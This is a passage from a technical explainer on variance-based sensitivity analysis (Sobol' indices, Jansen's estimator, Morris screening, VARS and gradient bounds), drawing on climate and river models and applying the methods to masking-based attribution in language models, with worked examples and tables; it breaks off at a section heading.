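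A later study by Lea and others, *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model*, found the same pattern in a more realistic setting. With weak winds, the simulated ocean was not chaotic, and the adjoint converged to a stable value as the runs got longer. With stronger winds, the ocean became chaotic and the adjoint diverged, but changing the wind directly still gave stable results.

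Chaos is a reason to take larger steps, but it does not require modellers to change several inputs together. The finite changes that Lea and colleagues recommend alter one input at a time, so they would still miss interactions between inputs.

The result also does not transfer directly to language models. A climate simulation can repeat the same unstable step any number of times, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. The closest parallel is the shattered gradients that Balduzzi and colleagues found in deep networks, and skip connections weaken that effect.

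### Which uncertainties matter for clouds?

In *The magnitude and causes of uncertainty in global model simulations*, Lee, Pringle and colleagues (2013) applied variance-based analysis to a global model of aerosols, the small particles suspended in the air. Some aerosols act as cloud condensation nuclei, the particles on which cloud droplets form. The number of these nuclei affects how much sunlight clouds reflect, and aerosols were among the largest uncertainties in estimates of human influence on the climate.

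Six aerosol experts, guided by a statistician, chose the uncertain parameters. For each, they agreed on a range very likely to contain the true value, and on how probable the values within it were. They began with 37 parameters and dropped nine after a preliminary study. Of the remaining 28 parameters, 14 described emissions, ten processes such as the removal of particles from the air, and four how the model represents particle sizes.

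Each run simulated 15 months with the changed parameters and took about 22 hours on 32 processor cores. Ten thousand runs done one after another would have taken 26 years. Lee and colleagues did 168 runs, six per parameter. They divided each parameter's range into 168 intervals and used every interval once, choosing combinations that were as far apart as possible.

Lee and colleagues used these runs to build surrogates, fast statistical models that predict the full model's output for untried parameter values. They built one for each of 8,192 grid boxes in each month, about 98,000 in all, and checked them against 84 further runs. In most boxes, over 90% of the new results fell within the surrogate's 95% confidence interval. They then sampled the surrogates thousands of times with an extended version of FAST and divided up the variance.

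The standard deviation of the number of nuclei was about 30% of the mean over some oceans, and 40% to 100% over most land and at high latitudes. Averaged over the globe, the most important process was dry deposition (particles settling on or sticking to the surface) of the size class that contains most of the nuclei. Emissions mattered most over land, and processes in the air over the oceans. The size of newly emitted particles contributed about twice as much uncertainty as their total mass. For two parameters describing sulfate particles that form in the plumes of power stations and volcanoes, interactions accounted for up to 20% of the variance in places.

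These rankings depend on the experts' ranges. The range for dry deposition was wide, from a tenth of the usual rate to ten times it, and a narrower range would have lowered its share of the uncertainty. But a wide range does not guarantee a large share. Lee and colleagues varied the rate at which new particles form high in the atmosphere by a factor of 1,000, and this had a negligible effect on the uncertainty at cloud level.

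They warn that the result does not mean a model could leave out this formation of new particles, a major source of cloud nuclei, because the analysis compared slow and fast rates but never set the rate to zero. A low share of variance therefore does not show that an input can be left out unless the range tested includes its absence. Saturation creates a similar problem for gradients.

Lee and colleagues also avoided the problem of chaos by using recorded weather from 2008, so every run had the same winds and rain. They explain that if the model had generated its own weather, the extra variability would have prevented them from dividing the variance among the parameters in this way.

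### How far did practice change?

Global methods are well established, but many modellers do not use them. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. Of these, 41% used global sensitivity analysis, 34% used one-at-a-time analysis, and the other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. Saltelli and colleagues consider one-at-a-time analysis adequate only for linear models, and only 7% of the papers used a model that was clearly linear.

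The share of global analyses was over 70% in immunology and microbiology, around half in engineering and about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. It was also fairly low in earth and environmental science, even though those fields use large computer models.

Tarantola and colleagues searched a much larger collection of 16,513 documents and found that global methods still made up only about a fifth. This does not show a decline from Saltelli and colleagues' figure, because the two studies counted global methods differently. Saltelli and colleagues read the papers and counted even a simple plot of the output against randomly sampled inputs as global. Tarantola and colleagues searched abstracts and keywords for the phrase "global sensitivity analysis", which misses papers that use a global method without naming it.

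Both groups include leading advocates of global methods, and their categories reflect this. Saltelli and colleagues classify adjoints as one-at-a-time analysis because each derivative holds the other inputs fixed, even though one backward run computes all the derivatives. That is fair for the papers they searched for, which were about large uncertainties. But using an adjoint shouldn't count as bad practice when a weather forecaster wants to know the effect of small changes to today's conditions.

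Saltelli and colleagues suggest some practical reasons for the slow uptake of global methods. These methods require statistical training, and unusual combinations of inputs are more likely to crash a model (which also makes them a good way to find bugs). One-at-a-time results are easier to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the one input that changed. Saltelli and colleagues also suggest that modellers may not want to publish the wide range of outcomes that an honest analysis could produce.

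### Tracing errors to components

Even a perfect ranking of inputs may not make people trust a model. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that climate models earned trust partly because scientists could trace the models' successes and failures to particular components. They distinguish this component-level understanding from statistical understanding, which covers only how outputs depend on inputs. They class gradient explanations as statistical, along with methods that alter the input and observe the result.

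One of their examples dates from 1995, when Peter Gleckler and colleagues studied atmospheric models that implied the oceans were carrying heat in the wrong direction, northwards in part of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected that the models' handling of clouds was the cause. When they replaced the simulated effects of clouds on radiation with observed ones and recalculated the heat transport, it turned towards the pole. More recently, a climate model called CESM2 became unstable when scientists used it to simulate the last ice age. They fixed the problem by going back to an older version of the component for cloud particles, which led them to an error in the particle concentrations.

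Gleckler's test closely resembles activation patching, with observations in place of activations from a reference prompt. O'Loughlin and colleagues draw a similar parallel with work on an image generator, in which switching off certain groups of neurons removed trees or doors from the picture. But climate scientists know what a cloud component should produce because they built it to represent clouds. An attention head has no assigned function before training, so researchers have to work out what it does before they can call its output an error.

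In these examples, tracing errors helped scientists fix models. But the examples are selected cases, and they do not measure how much tracing errors contributed to trust compared with, say, a record of accurate predictions. The two kinds of understanding also overlap in practice. Most of the parameters that Lee and colleagues varied belong to an identifiable process or emission source, so modellers can use the rankings to see which parts to improve. O'Loughlin and colleagues themselves note that varying a model's parameters can expose weaknesses in its components.

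They also acknowledge that climate models are only loosely modular. The components affect one another as the simulation runs, so scientists cannot always trace an error to a single component. Replacing components one at a time could then miss the cause, for the same reason that changing inputs one at a time misses interactions.

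## How does variance-based sensitivity analysis work?

A model with three inputs is enough to show how variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance of an output among the inputs and their interactions:

Y = X₁ + X₂X₃

Each input is independent of the others and equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The gradient of Y is (1, X₃, X₂). At the centre, where every input is 0, the gradient is (1, 0, 0), so a local analysis there would treat X₂ and X₃ as irrelevant. Changing one input at a time from the centre would also miss their effect. But if all three inputs start at 1, moving X₂ to −1 lowers Y from 2 to 0.

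### Main effects and interactions

An input spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3. Because its mean is 0, this is the average of its square. The product X₂X₃ also has a mean of 0, so its variance is the average of X₂² times the average of X₃², or 1/9. The variance of Y is therefore 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. X₁ accounts for 75% of it and the product for 25%.

The same can be done for other functions by writing them as a sum:

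f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the mean output. The main effect fᵢ is the average output at a given value of xᵢ, with all the other inputs varying, minus f₀. The interaction fᵢⱼ is the average output at given values of xᵢ and xⱼ, minus f₀ and the two main effects. Terms for three or more inputs follow the same pattern. In the example, X₂X₃ averages 0 over X₃ whatever the value of X₂, so X₂ has no main effect. X₃ has no main effect either, so the whole product is an interaction.

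As in the coin-flip example, the shares depend on how the inputs vary. If X₂ runs from 0 to 2 instead, its mean is 1, and the product can be written as X₃ + (X₂ − 1)X₃. X₃ then has a main effect that accounts for 43% of the variance, and the interaction for only 14%.

The variances of the terms add up to the variance of Y only because the inputs are independent, which makes the terms uncorrelated. If X₃ always equalled X₂, then Y would be X₁ + X₂². Knowing X₁ would explain 79% of the variance, and knowing X₂ or X₃ would explain 21% each, so the three shares would total 121%. Yet with X₃ fixed, X₂ could not vary, so it would seem to contribute nothing.

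### The two indices

A function of k inputs has up to 2ᵏ − 1 shares of variance, or more than a million for 20 inputs. Modellers therefore usually report only two numbers for each input, the first-order index Sᵢ and the total index Tᵢ:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

E stands for an average, and the bar means "given". For the first-order index, we fix Xᵢ, average the output over all the other inputs, and measure how much that average varies with Xᵢ. For the total index, we fix everything except Xᵢ, measure the variance that Xᵢ still produces, and average that variance over all settings of the other inputs. For example, with X₁ and X₃ fixed, X₂ produces a variance of X₃²/3. This averages 1/9 over the range of X₃, and dividing by the output's variance of 4/9 gives a total index of 0.25.

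| Input | Gradient at the centre | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The total indices add up to 1.25 because both X₂ and X₃ include their shared interaction.

Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, describe different uses for the two indices. The first-order index helps modellers decide which uncertain input to investigate first, and a total index near zero identifies an input they can safely fix. X₂ shows why modellers need both. Learning that X₂ was 0 would lower the variance of Y from 4/9 to 1/3, but learning that it was 1 would raise the variance to 2/3. On average the variance would stay at 4/9, so we wouldn't expect measuring X₂ alone to reduce the uncertainty. But fixing X₂ at 0 in the model would remove a quarter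 of the variance.

Using either index means assuming that variance adequately summarizes how much the output varies. De Carlo, Parimbelli and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing δ-XAI*, warn that variance can mislead when the output is highly skewed or has several peaks. Suppose one input adds 1 to the output half the time, and another adds 5 in 1% of cases. Each accounts for about half the variance, although the second adds nothing in 99% of cases.

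### Estimating the indices from samples

Modellers can rarely calculate these averages exactly, so they estimate them by running the model on random inputs. The usual scheme has five steps:

1. Draw N random settings of all k inputs and write them as the rows of a table, A.
2. Draw another N settings independently and write them as a second table, B.
3. For each input i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B.
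4. Run the model on every row of A and of each copy.
5. For each input, compare the outputs of A with those of the matching copy.

Here is one row for the example:

| Row | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.14 |
| A with X₁ from B | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.56 |
| A with X₂ from B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| A with X₃ from B | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.46 |

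Michiel Jansen's formula for the total index, published in 1999, is

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ (output of A − output of A with Xᵢ from B)² / Var(Y)

The two outputs in each pair come from inputs that differ only in Xᵢ, whose two values are drawn independently. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, so the formula divides by 2. In the row above, swapping X₂ changes the output by 0.9, and half the square of this is 0.405. Averaged over many rows, this quantity approaches 1/9, the variance due to X₂. With 1,000 rows, the estimate of the total index would typically be within about 0.015 of the true value, 0.25.

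The same runs can also give the first-order index if the modeller runs the model on B. B and the copy of A with Xᵢ from B have only Xᵢ in common, so half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the variance that remains when Xᵢ is fixed. Dividing this by Var(Y) and subtracting from 1 gives Sᵢ. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses Jansen's formulas for both indices because they are more numerically stable than the alternatives, especially in strongly nonlinear models. The total indices take N(k + 1) runs, and both sets take N(k + 2), or 5,000 runs for three inputs and 1,000 rows.

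The choice of formula can greatly affect how accurately inputs are ranked. Puy, Becker and colleagues compared eight formulas for the total index in 18,432 tests, using randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. For Jansen's formula and three others, the median correlation between the estimated and true rankings was about 0.9. For the other four, it was about 0.35 or lower, and some of their estimates were negative or above 1, which is impossible for a share. The "true" rankings came from Jansen's formula with a larger sample, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

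Part of the reason is that some of the weaker formulas multiply outputs instead of subtracting them. Suppose we add 100 to Y, which changes none of the indices. Jansen's formula gives the same result because the 100 cancels in each difference. Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli's formula averages products of outputs and subtracts that average from the squared mean plus the variance. The products are now around 10,000. With 1,000 random rows, its typical error in estimating the 1/9 due to X₂ would be about 1.5, more than ten times the quantity itself.

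Even good formulas can give inconsistent estimates in small samples. An input's total index includes its main effect, so it can never be lower than its first-order index. But *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) points out that a widely used pair of formulas does not guarantee that the estimates will follow this rule.

### Morris screening

Max Morris published a cheaper method in 1991. It starts from a random point on a grid and moves one input by a fixed step Δ, then another, until every input has moved once. Each move gives an elementary effect:

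(output after the move − output before it) / Δ

A path takes k + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect for each of the k inputs. The modeller repeats this from several starting points and looks at the mean and standard deviation of each input's effects.

In the example, the elementary effect of X₁ is always 1. The effect of X₂ equals whatever value X₃ has at the time. If the starting points cover the range evenly, the effects of X₂ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The mean alone would repeat the mistake of the gradient at the centre, because positive and negative effects cancel. Francesca Campolongo and co-workers therefore proposed averaging the absolute values, which gives 0.5 for X₂. (SmoothGrad, which averages signed gradients, would also give X₂ a score of zero at the centre.)

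*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) explains that the results separate inputs with negligible effects from those with large linear effects and those whose effects are nonlinear or involve interactions. The method cannot tell nonlinearity from interaction. Morris himself mentioned this limitation, according to *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019). For example, X₂ has a nonlinear effect but no interactions in the function X₁ + ½X₂². The function's slope with respect to X₂ is X₂, which has the same mean and spread as the slope with respect to X₃ in the original example, so the two cases look identical when the steps are small.

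Morris screening and Jansen's formula both use the change in output when only one input moves. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (2017) notes that each difference in Jansen's formula is therefore an elementary effect, as in Morris screening. Jansen's formula squares this change without dividing by the length of the step, so its average is a share of the variance. Morris's averages are not shares of the variance and mainly serve to rank the inputs.

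Ranking inputs with Morris screening takes far fewer runs than calculating their Sobol' indices. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that a variance-based analysis of a model with 12 inputs takes at least 14,000 runs, about 100 times as many as Morris screening. Many modellers therefore use Morris to eliminate most of the inputs, then calculate Sobol' indices for the rest. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025) starts with Morris because its model of blood-cell production has many inputs.

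### How far apart should the compared points be?

Morris's results can depend on the size of the step. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, point out that a large step misses features of the function much narrower than the step itself. Saman Razavi and Hoshin Gupta developed Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces, or VARS, in 2016 to measure sensitivity over a range of distances. For each input i and distance h, VARS computes

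γᵢ(h) = ½ × average of (output after raising xᵢ by h − output before)²

To see what this adds, take a function with one steady input and one rippling input:

f = X₁ + 0.2 sin(10πX₂)

γ is about 19 times as large for X₂ as for X₁ when points are 0.02 apart, but only a third as large when they are 0.5 apart. The ripples are steep, but X₂ can never change the output by more than 0.4, whereas X₁ can change it by 2. The total indices, 0.06 for X₂ and 0.94 for X₁, average over all distances between random pairs, so they don't show how steep the ripples are.

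VARS runs the model at evenly spaced points along each input's axis, starting from several random centres. According to the University of Saskatchewan's *Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces (VARS)* page, the original version assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed. Later versions handle other distributions and correlated inputs, and one is for explaining machine-learning models.

VARS can also estimate the total index, and Razavi and Gupta reported that it needed 20 to 100 times fewer runs than a standard formula. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2020), in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?*, object that the formula they compared it with was one of the least accurate. In their 4,096 tests, the median correlation with the true indices was 0.97 for VARS and 0.99 for Jansen's formula. VARS did slightly better only when there were fewer than about 50 runs per input.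 Saltelli is a leading advocate of Sobol' indices, and Razavi and Gupta also have a stake in the result, but the scores are so similar that a large general advantage for VARS seems unlikely.

The better reason to use VARS is to see how sensitivity changes with distance, but few people seem to use it that way. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli could identify the measure used in 12 applications by researchers other than Razavi and Gupta, and nine of these relied on a single summary number.

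### A bound from squared gradients

As the distance h shrinks, 2γᵢ(h)/h² approaches the average squared gradient:

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

The measure ν is the most useful of what Kucherenko and Iooss call derivative-based global sensitivity measures. The derivatives are local, but they are taken at points across the whole range of inputs, and squaring them stops positive and negative values from cancelling. In the original example, ν is 1 for X₁ and 1/3 for both X₂ and X₃.

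Ilya Sobol' and Sergei Kucherenko proved that this average limits the total index for uniform and normal inputs, and later work extended the result to many other distributions:

Tᵢ ≤ Cᵢνᵢ / Var(Y)

The constant Cᵢ depends only on the distribution of input i. For a uniform input, it is the squared width of the range divided by π², and for a normal input, it is the variance. Each input in the example has a range of width 2, so C = 4/π² ≈ 0.405. The bound for X₂ is 0.405 × (1/3) / (4/9) ≈ 0.30, compared with a true total index of 0.25. The bound for X₁ is 0.91, compared with a true index of 0.75.

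The proof uses the Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of one variable by C times its average squared slope. For example, when X₁ is fixed and X₃ is fixed at 0.6, Y is a straight line in X₂ with a slope of 0.6. Its variance is 0.36/3 = 0.12, which is below the limit of 0.405 × 0.36 ≈ 0.146. Averaging both sides of the inequality over X₁ and X₃ and dividing by Var(Y) gives the bound on the total index of X₂.

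For uniform inputs, the limit is exact if the function is half a sine wave, rising from one end of the range to the other. For a straight line, it is about 1.22 times too high, which accounts for the gap in the example. A variant of the bound gives less weight to gradients near the ends of the range:

Tᵢ ≤ ½E[(1 − xᵢ²)(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] / Var(Y)

This version applies to inputs between −1 and 1, is exact for straight lines, and gives 0.25 for X₂. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends the idea to other weights and distributions.

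The bound can be far too high for other functions. In the function with ripples, ν is about 20 for X₂ and 1 for X₁, so squared gradients rank the inputs in the wrong order. The bound for X₂ is about 23, which is useless because no total index can exceed 1. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two rankings may differ greatly in highly nonlinear models. The bound can therefore prove that an input matters little, but not that it matters much.

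Chaotic models are an extreme case. For the rippled function modelled on Lea and colleagues' climate averages, the mean squared derivative is about 50 million, and sampling more points would not reduce it. Jansen's formula would still work because it compares outputs at points a finite distance apart.

### Ruling out inputs to a river model

The bound is most useful when a model has many inputs and an adjoint. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, computing all the derivatives at a point then takes no more than four to six times the computation of an ordinary run, however many inputs there are. Jansen's formula needs k + 1 runs per row for k inputs, or 38 runs for 37 inputs. Squared gradients also generally need fewer sample points to give a stable result.

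Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, applied the bound to a model of flood levels on the French river Vienne. Its 37 inputs were the flow of water, 24 friction coefficients and 12 adjustments to the slope of the riverbed. An earlier study had used 20,000 adjoint gradients to show that 32 of them had bounds close to zero. The table shows the other five. Roustant and colleagues calculated better values of C for the two slopes and the flow:

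| Input | True total index | Earlier bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, section 11 | 0.456 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Friction, section 12 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Slope, section 11 | 0.293 | 1.844 | 0.288 |
| Slope, section 12 | 0.015 | 0.116 | 0.017 |
| Flow | 0.239 | 1.504 | 0.235 |

The two friction bounds did not change, because the earlier study already used the best constant for uniform inputs. A 5% cut-off on the improved bounds leaves only three of the 37 inputs. Two of the bounds are slightly below the true values, which Roustant and colleagues attribute to sampling error. They used 20,000 gradients for demonstration and say that industrial studies use 100 to 1,000.

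### When can sampled gradients rule out an input?

Gradients from many points can therefore give good evidence that an input has little effect, which a single gradient cannot. In the original example, the gradient for X₂ is zero at the centre. At a random point, it has a 10% chance of being between −0.1 and 0.1, and the chance of this happening at all ten of ten independent random points is one in ten billion. If the squared gradients for an input were tiny across a large sample, a modeller would have good reason to fix that input at a constant value.

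This reasoning requires independent inputs, as the Sobol' indices themselves do, and a function smooth enough for its derivative to account for all its changes. The function can have kinks, as a ReLU does, but not jumps. For example, a function that is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has none. Random sampling would give ν = 0, although the input completely determines the output. Continuity is not enough either. Roustant and colleagues mention the Cantor function, which climbs from 0 to 1 without a jump even though its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

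The bound holds only if the input's distribution has no gaps. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input that always lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. If the output is 0 on the lower interval, 1 on the upper one, and rises smoothly in between, every sampled gradient is zero because no sample falls in the gap. The coin-flip masks described earlier are an extreme case, since each word is either kept or removed and its input takes only two values. The bound therefore does not apply to them, even if the model is smooth.

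The average squared gradients also depend on how the inputs are scaled. For the sum of two independent standard normal inputs, each total index is ½, exactly equal to its bound. Roustant and colleagues show that if a modeller replaces each input with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, the total indices stay the same but the average squared gradients become infinite. This happens because, near 0 and 1, a small change in percentile corresponds to a very large change in the original input.

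The bound applies to the true average of the squared gradients, not to an estimate from a few points. In a test function with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss found that estimates from fewer than 30 points could fall below the true total index. The risk is greatest when the output is flat almost everywhere and changes sharply in a small region. Suppose all of an input's effect occurs in the middle 1% of its range. Then 100 random gradients have a 37% chance of all missing this region and being zero. But each of Jansen's comparisons uses two random values of the input, which fall on opposite sides of the region about half the time, so ten comparisons would all miss the effect only about once in a thousand tries.

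## What would be varied in a language model, and over which distribution?

Before applying variance-based analysis to a language model, a researcher has to choose what to vary and how often each variation occurs. A climate modeller can ask experts for a plausible range for how fast particles settle out of the air, but the word "France" in "The capital of France is" has no such range. Two careful researchers could therefore choose differently and get different results for the same model.

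### Masks, words, prompts and activations

One option is to remove random tokens, words or sentences from a single prompt by masking them. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masks single words in film reviews and whole sentences in questions about Wikipedia articles.

"Removing" a word usually means replacing it with something else. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three kinds of replacement: a fixed reference value, a random value drawn without regard to the other inputs, and a random value that fits the other inputs. In the prompt about France, these might produce "The capital of [blank] is", "The capital of slowly is" and "The capital of Peru is". The last version tests whether the answer depends on which country the prompt names, but not whether it depends on the prompt naming a country at all.

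A researcher can also study the replacements. For example, a prompt template might have one slot for a country and another for the wording of the request, with ten options for each. The indices then divide the variance between the country and the wording. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, warn against turning each option into its own on/off input. A slot can hold only one option at a time, so this coding creates interactions that do not come from the model.

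A researcher can vary whole prompts by sampling many real requests and relating the output to features of the requests, such as length or language. They can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the model's internal activations. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) does this for image models by randomly setting internal concepts to zero, and Butler and colleagues mask attention heads in a language model.

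| What varies | A possible distribution | What the indices describe |
|---|---|---|
| Masks over one prompt | Each sentence stays with probability ½ | Which sentences this answer depends on |
| Words in a template | Each of ten options is equally likely | Which slots change the answer most |
| Whole prompts | A month of real requests | Which features explain differences between outputs |
| Internal activations | Each attention head stays on with probability ½ | Which components this answer depends on |

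A word can matter a lot in one of these analyses and very little in another. Masking "France" would probably ruin the model's answer about France's capital, but the word would explain almost none of the variance across a month of requests, because few of them mention it.

### Two redundant facts

Take again a document that gives the date of a battle in two sentences, either of which is enough for a correct answer. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the matching sentence stays and 0 if it goes. With 1 standing for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the output is

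f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Gradients and single removals give neither sentence any credit, as explained earlier.

If each sentence now stays with probability ½, the four masks are equally likely. The answer is right for three of them, so the output has a mean of ¾ and a variance of ¾ × ¼ = 3/16. The output is always 1 when the first sentence is present and averages ½ when it is absent. Both values are ¼ away from the mean, so the first sentence alone accounts for a variance of 1/16, and its first-order index is 1/3. The second sentence has the same index, and the remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, so each total index is 2/3.

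If each sentence instead stays 90% of the time, the first-order indices fall to 9% and the interaction rises to 82%.

At a keep probability of ½, the shares are the same as in the earlier example of a prompt that needs both of two words, so we cannot tell from the indices whether two parts are substitutes or the model needs both. At 90%, the two cases differ clearly. When the model needs both words, each accounts for 47% and the interaction for only 5%. Repeating the analysis with a second keep probability is one way to tell the cases apart.

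### Sobol' indices from Fourier coefficients

Computer scientists have long studied functions of on/off inputs with a version of Fourier analysis. In the notation that Butler and colleagues use, the output for any mask is a sum over sets of parts:

f(mask) = Σ F(A) × (−1)^(number of parts of A that the mask keeps)

The coefficient F(A) is the average, over all masks, of the output multiplied by the same +1 or −1. For two sentences there are four sets, and the coefficients are:

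| Set A | Either sentence is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | ¾ | ¼ |
| First only | −¼ | −¼ |
| Second only | −¼ | −¼ |
| Both | −¼ | +¼ |

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, show that these terms are the main effects and interactions of variance-based analysis if the masks are independent and keep each part with probability ½. Every term switches between +F(A) and −F(A) equally often, so its variance is F(A)². It follows that

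Var(f) = sum of F(A)² over all non-empty sets A

Sᵢ = F({i})² / Var(f)

Tᵢ = sum of F(A)² over all sets A that contain i / Var(f)

In the example, each of the three squared coefficients is 1/16. Dividing one of them by the sum of all three gives the first-order index of 1/3, and dividing the sum of the two that contain a given sentence by the same total gives the total index of 2/3. The numerator of the total index is known in this field as the influence of a variable (*A robust Khintchine inequality, and algorithms for computing optimal constants*, 2012).

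This link is useful because some algorithms look for the few large Fourier coefficients without running the model on every possible mask. A researcher can then approximate the Sobol' indices for all the parts by squaring and adding those coefficients. Squaring loses the sign of each coefficient, which also carries information. The coefficient for both sentences together is negative if either sentence is enough and positive if the model needs both.

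A researcher who masks a prompt chooses the distribution, and can flip a fair coin to decide whether to keep each input. Ferrere and colleagues (2026) object that real data rarely consist of independent inputs that are each on half the time, which is true of the tables of data they have in mind but doesn't apply to masking done this way. For other keep probabilities, *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) gives an adjusted version, which subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation before multiplying inputs together.

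### When words depend on one another

Masking words independently avoids statistical dependence between inputs, but sampling natural text does not. Suppose a company's model flags messages that contain "refund" and ignores "please". Each word appears in half of the messages, and 90% of messages contain both words or neither. Knowing whether "refund" is present explains all the variance in the output. Knowing whether "please" is present explains 64%, because it helps predict whether "refund" is present. The first-order indices add up to 164%. The total index is zero for "please" and 36% for "refund", which is lower than the first-order index for "refund". This is impossible with independent inputs.

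The simplest remedy is to treat the two words as one input, which then gets 100%. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) notes that grouping gives no information about the individual inputs. Grouping suits whole sentences and names like "New York". But a pronoun may depend on a name ten sentences earlier, and a researcher who grouped everything related could end up with a single group.

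Another approach is conditional sampling, which takes the inputs in some order and draws each one given those before it. A language model that generates text from left to right already works this way. Each input gets credit only for what it adds to the earlier ones. If "refund" comes first, it gets 100% and "please" gets nothing, but if "please" comes first, it gets 64% and "refund" gets 36%. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, note that this procedure has one version for each ordering of the inputs.

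Shapley effects, which Art Owen adapted from game theory, average the results over every order. "Refund" gets (100 + 36)/2 = 68% and "please" gets (64 + 0)/2 = 32%. Shapley effects are easy to read as shares because they are never negative and always add up to 100%. Here, though, they give almost a third of the credit to "please", which has no effect on the model's output. That may be acceptable for predicting which messages the model will flag, but it is misleading for finding out which words the model uses.

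If the two words always appeared together, each would get 50%. Iooss and Prieur report that this holds for any two inputs that determine each other. No analysis of such messages could reveal which word the model uses, because neither word would ever appear without the other. The researcher would have to edit the messages to separate the words.

Another option is to extend the decomposition itself to dependent inputs, as Ferrere and colleagues do in both papers. The terms may then be correlated, so their variances no longer add up to the total. If some combinations of inputs never occur, more than one decomposition fits the model, and the researcher has to pick one, usually the simplest. Text nearly always has this problem, since grammar and sense rule out most combinations of words. Calculating every interaction exactly is also practical only up to about 10,000 combinations, which four slots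 with ten possible words each would already reach.

### Masked text is unlike the training data

Separating words that normally occur together produces strange text, and a model may react to the strangeness. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with two versions of Gemma-2B. They altered the highest-scored tokens in sentences from film reviews, and counted a sentence as abnormal if it was less likely than 99% of the originals. With tokens ranked by the size of the gradient, the share of abnormal sentences was:

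| What happened to the tokens | Instruction-tuned model | Model fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 19.9% | 0.3% |
| Replaced with an "unknown" token | 97.5% | 0.6% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten by a second language model | 1.4% | 1.1% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which recommends a mask token because, it argues, the token removes a word's meaning without making the input abnormal. Whether a mask token does this probably depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a model that learns by filling in masked tokens, so the mask token comes to mean that there is no information at that position. Models that learn by predicting the next token are not trained this way.

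Fluent rewriting avoids strange text but adds new content. Replacing "dull" with "moving" in a review removes a criticism and also adds praise. The second model in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiment was also given a target label, so it generated replacements meant to change the answer. A Sobol' analysis would need replacements from a model without such a target, or the indices would reflect that targeting as well as the original model's behaviour.

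Strange inputs can also push all the predictions in the same direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study this effect in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. It tends to grow as more of the input goes missing, and it can distort Sobol' indices without changing their ranking. Suppose one word really raises the output by 0.1, and removing any of 100 irrelevant words lowers it by 0.01 just because the text looks odder. With independent masks that keep half the words, the important word accounts for 50% of the variance, and the irrelevant words account for the other half, at 0.5% each.

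Sridhar and colleagues' correction applies a linear adjustment to the model's output logits without changing the model. They fit the adjustment so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the full inputs, preferably with a separate adjustment for each removal rate. It reduced the bias in tests that included Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. However, the fitting treats every change in the answer as an error, although removing real evidence should change it. The adjustment does not account for which words are missing, so it cannot restore a particular word's contribution, but it could make all the contributions look smaller or larger than they are.

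An easier precaution is to mask whole sentences, which leaves grammatical text, and to repeat the analysis with a different kind of replacement. Keeping 90% of the text also makes the prompts more natural. But in the example of the two redundant facts, the model would then answer wrongly for only one mask in 100, so the researcher would need many more runs to see the effect.

### Which way did a word push?

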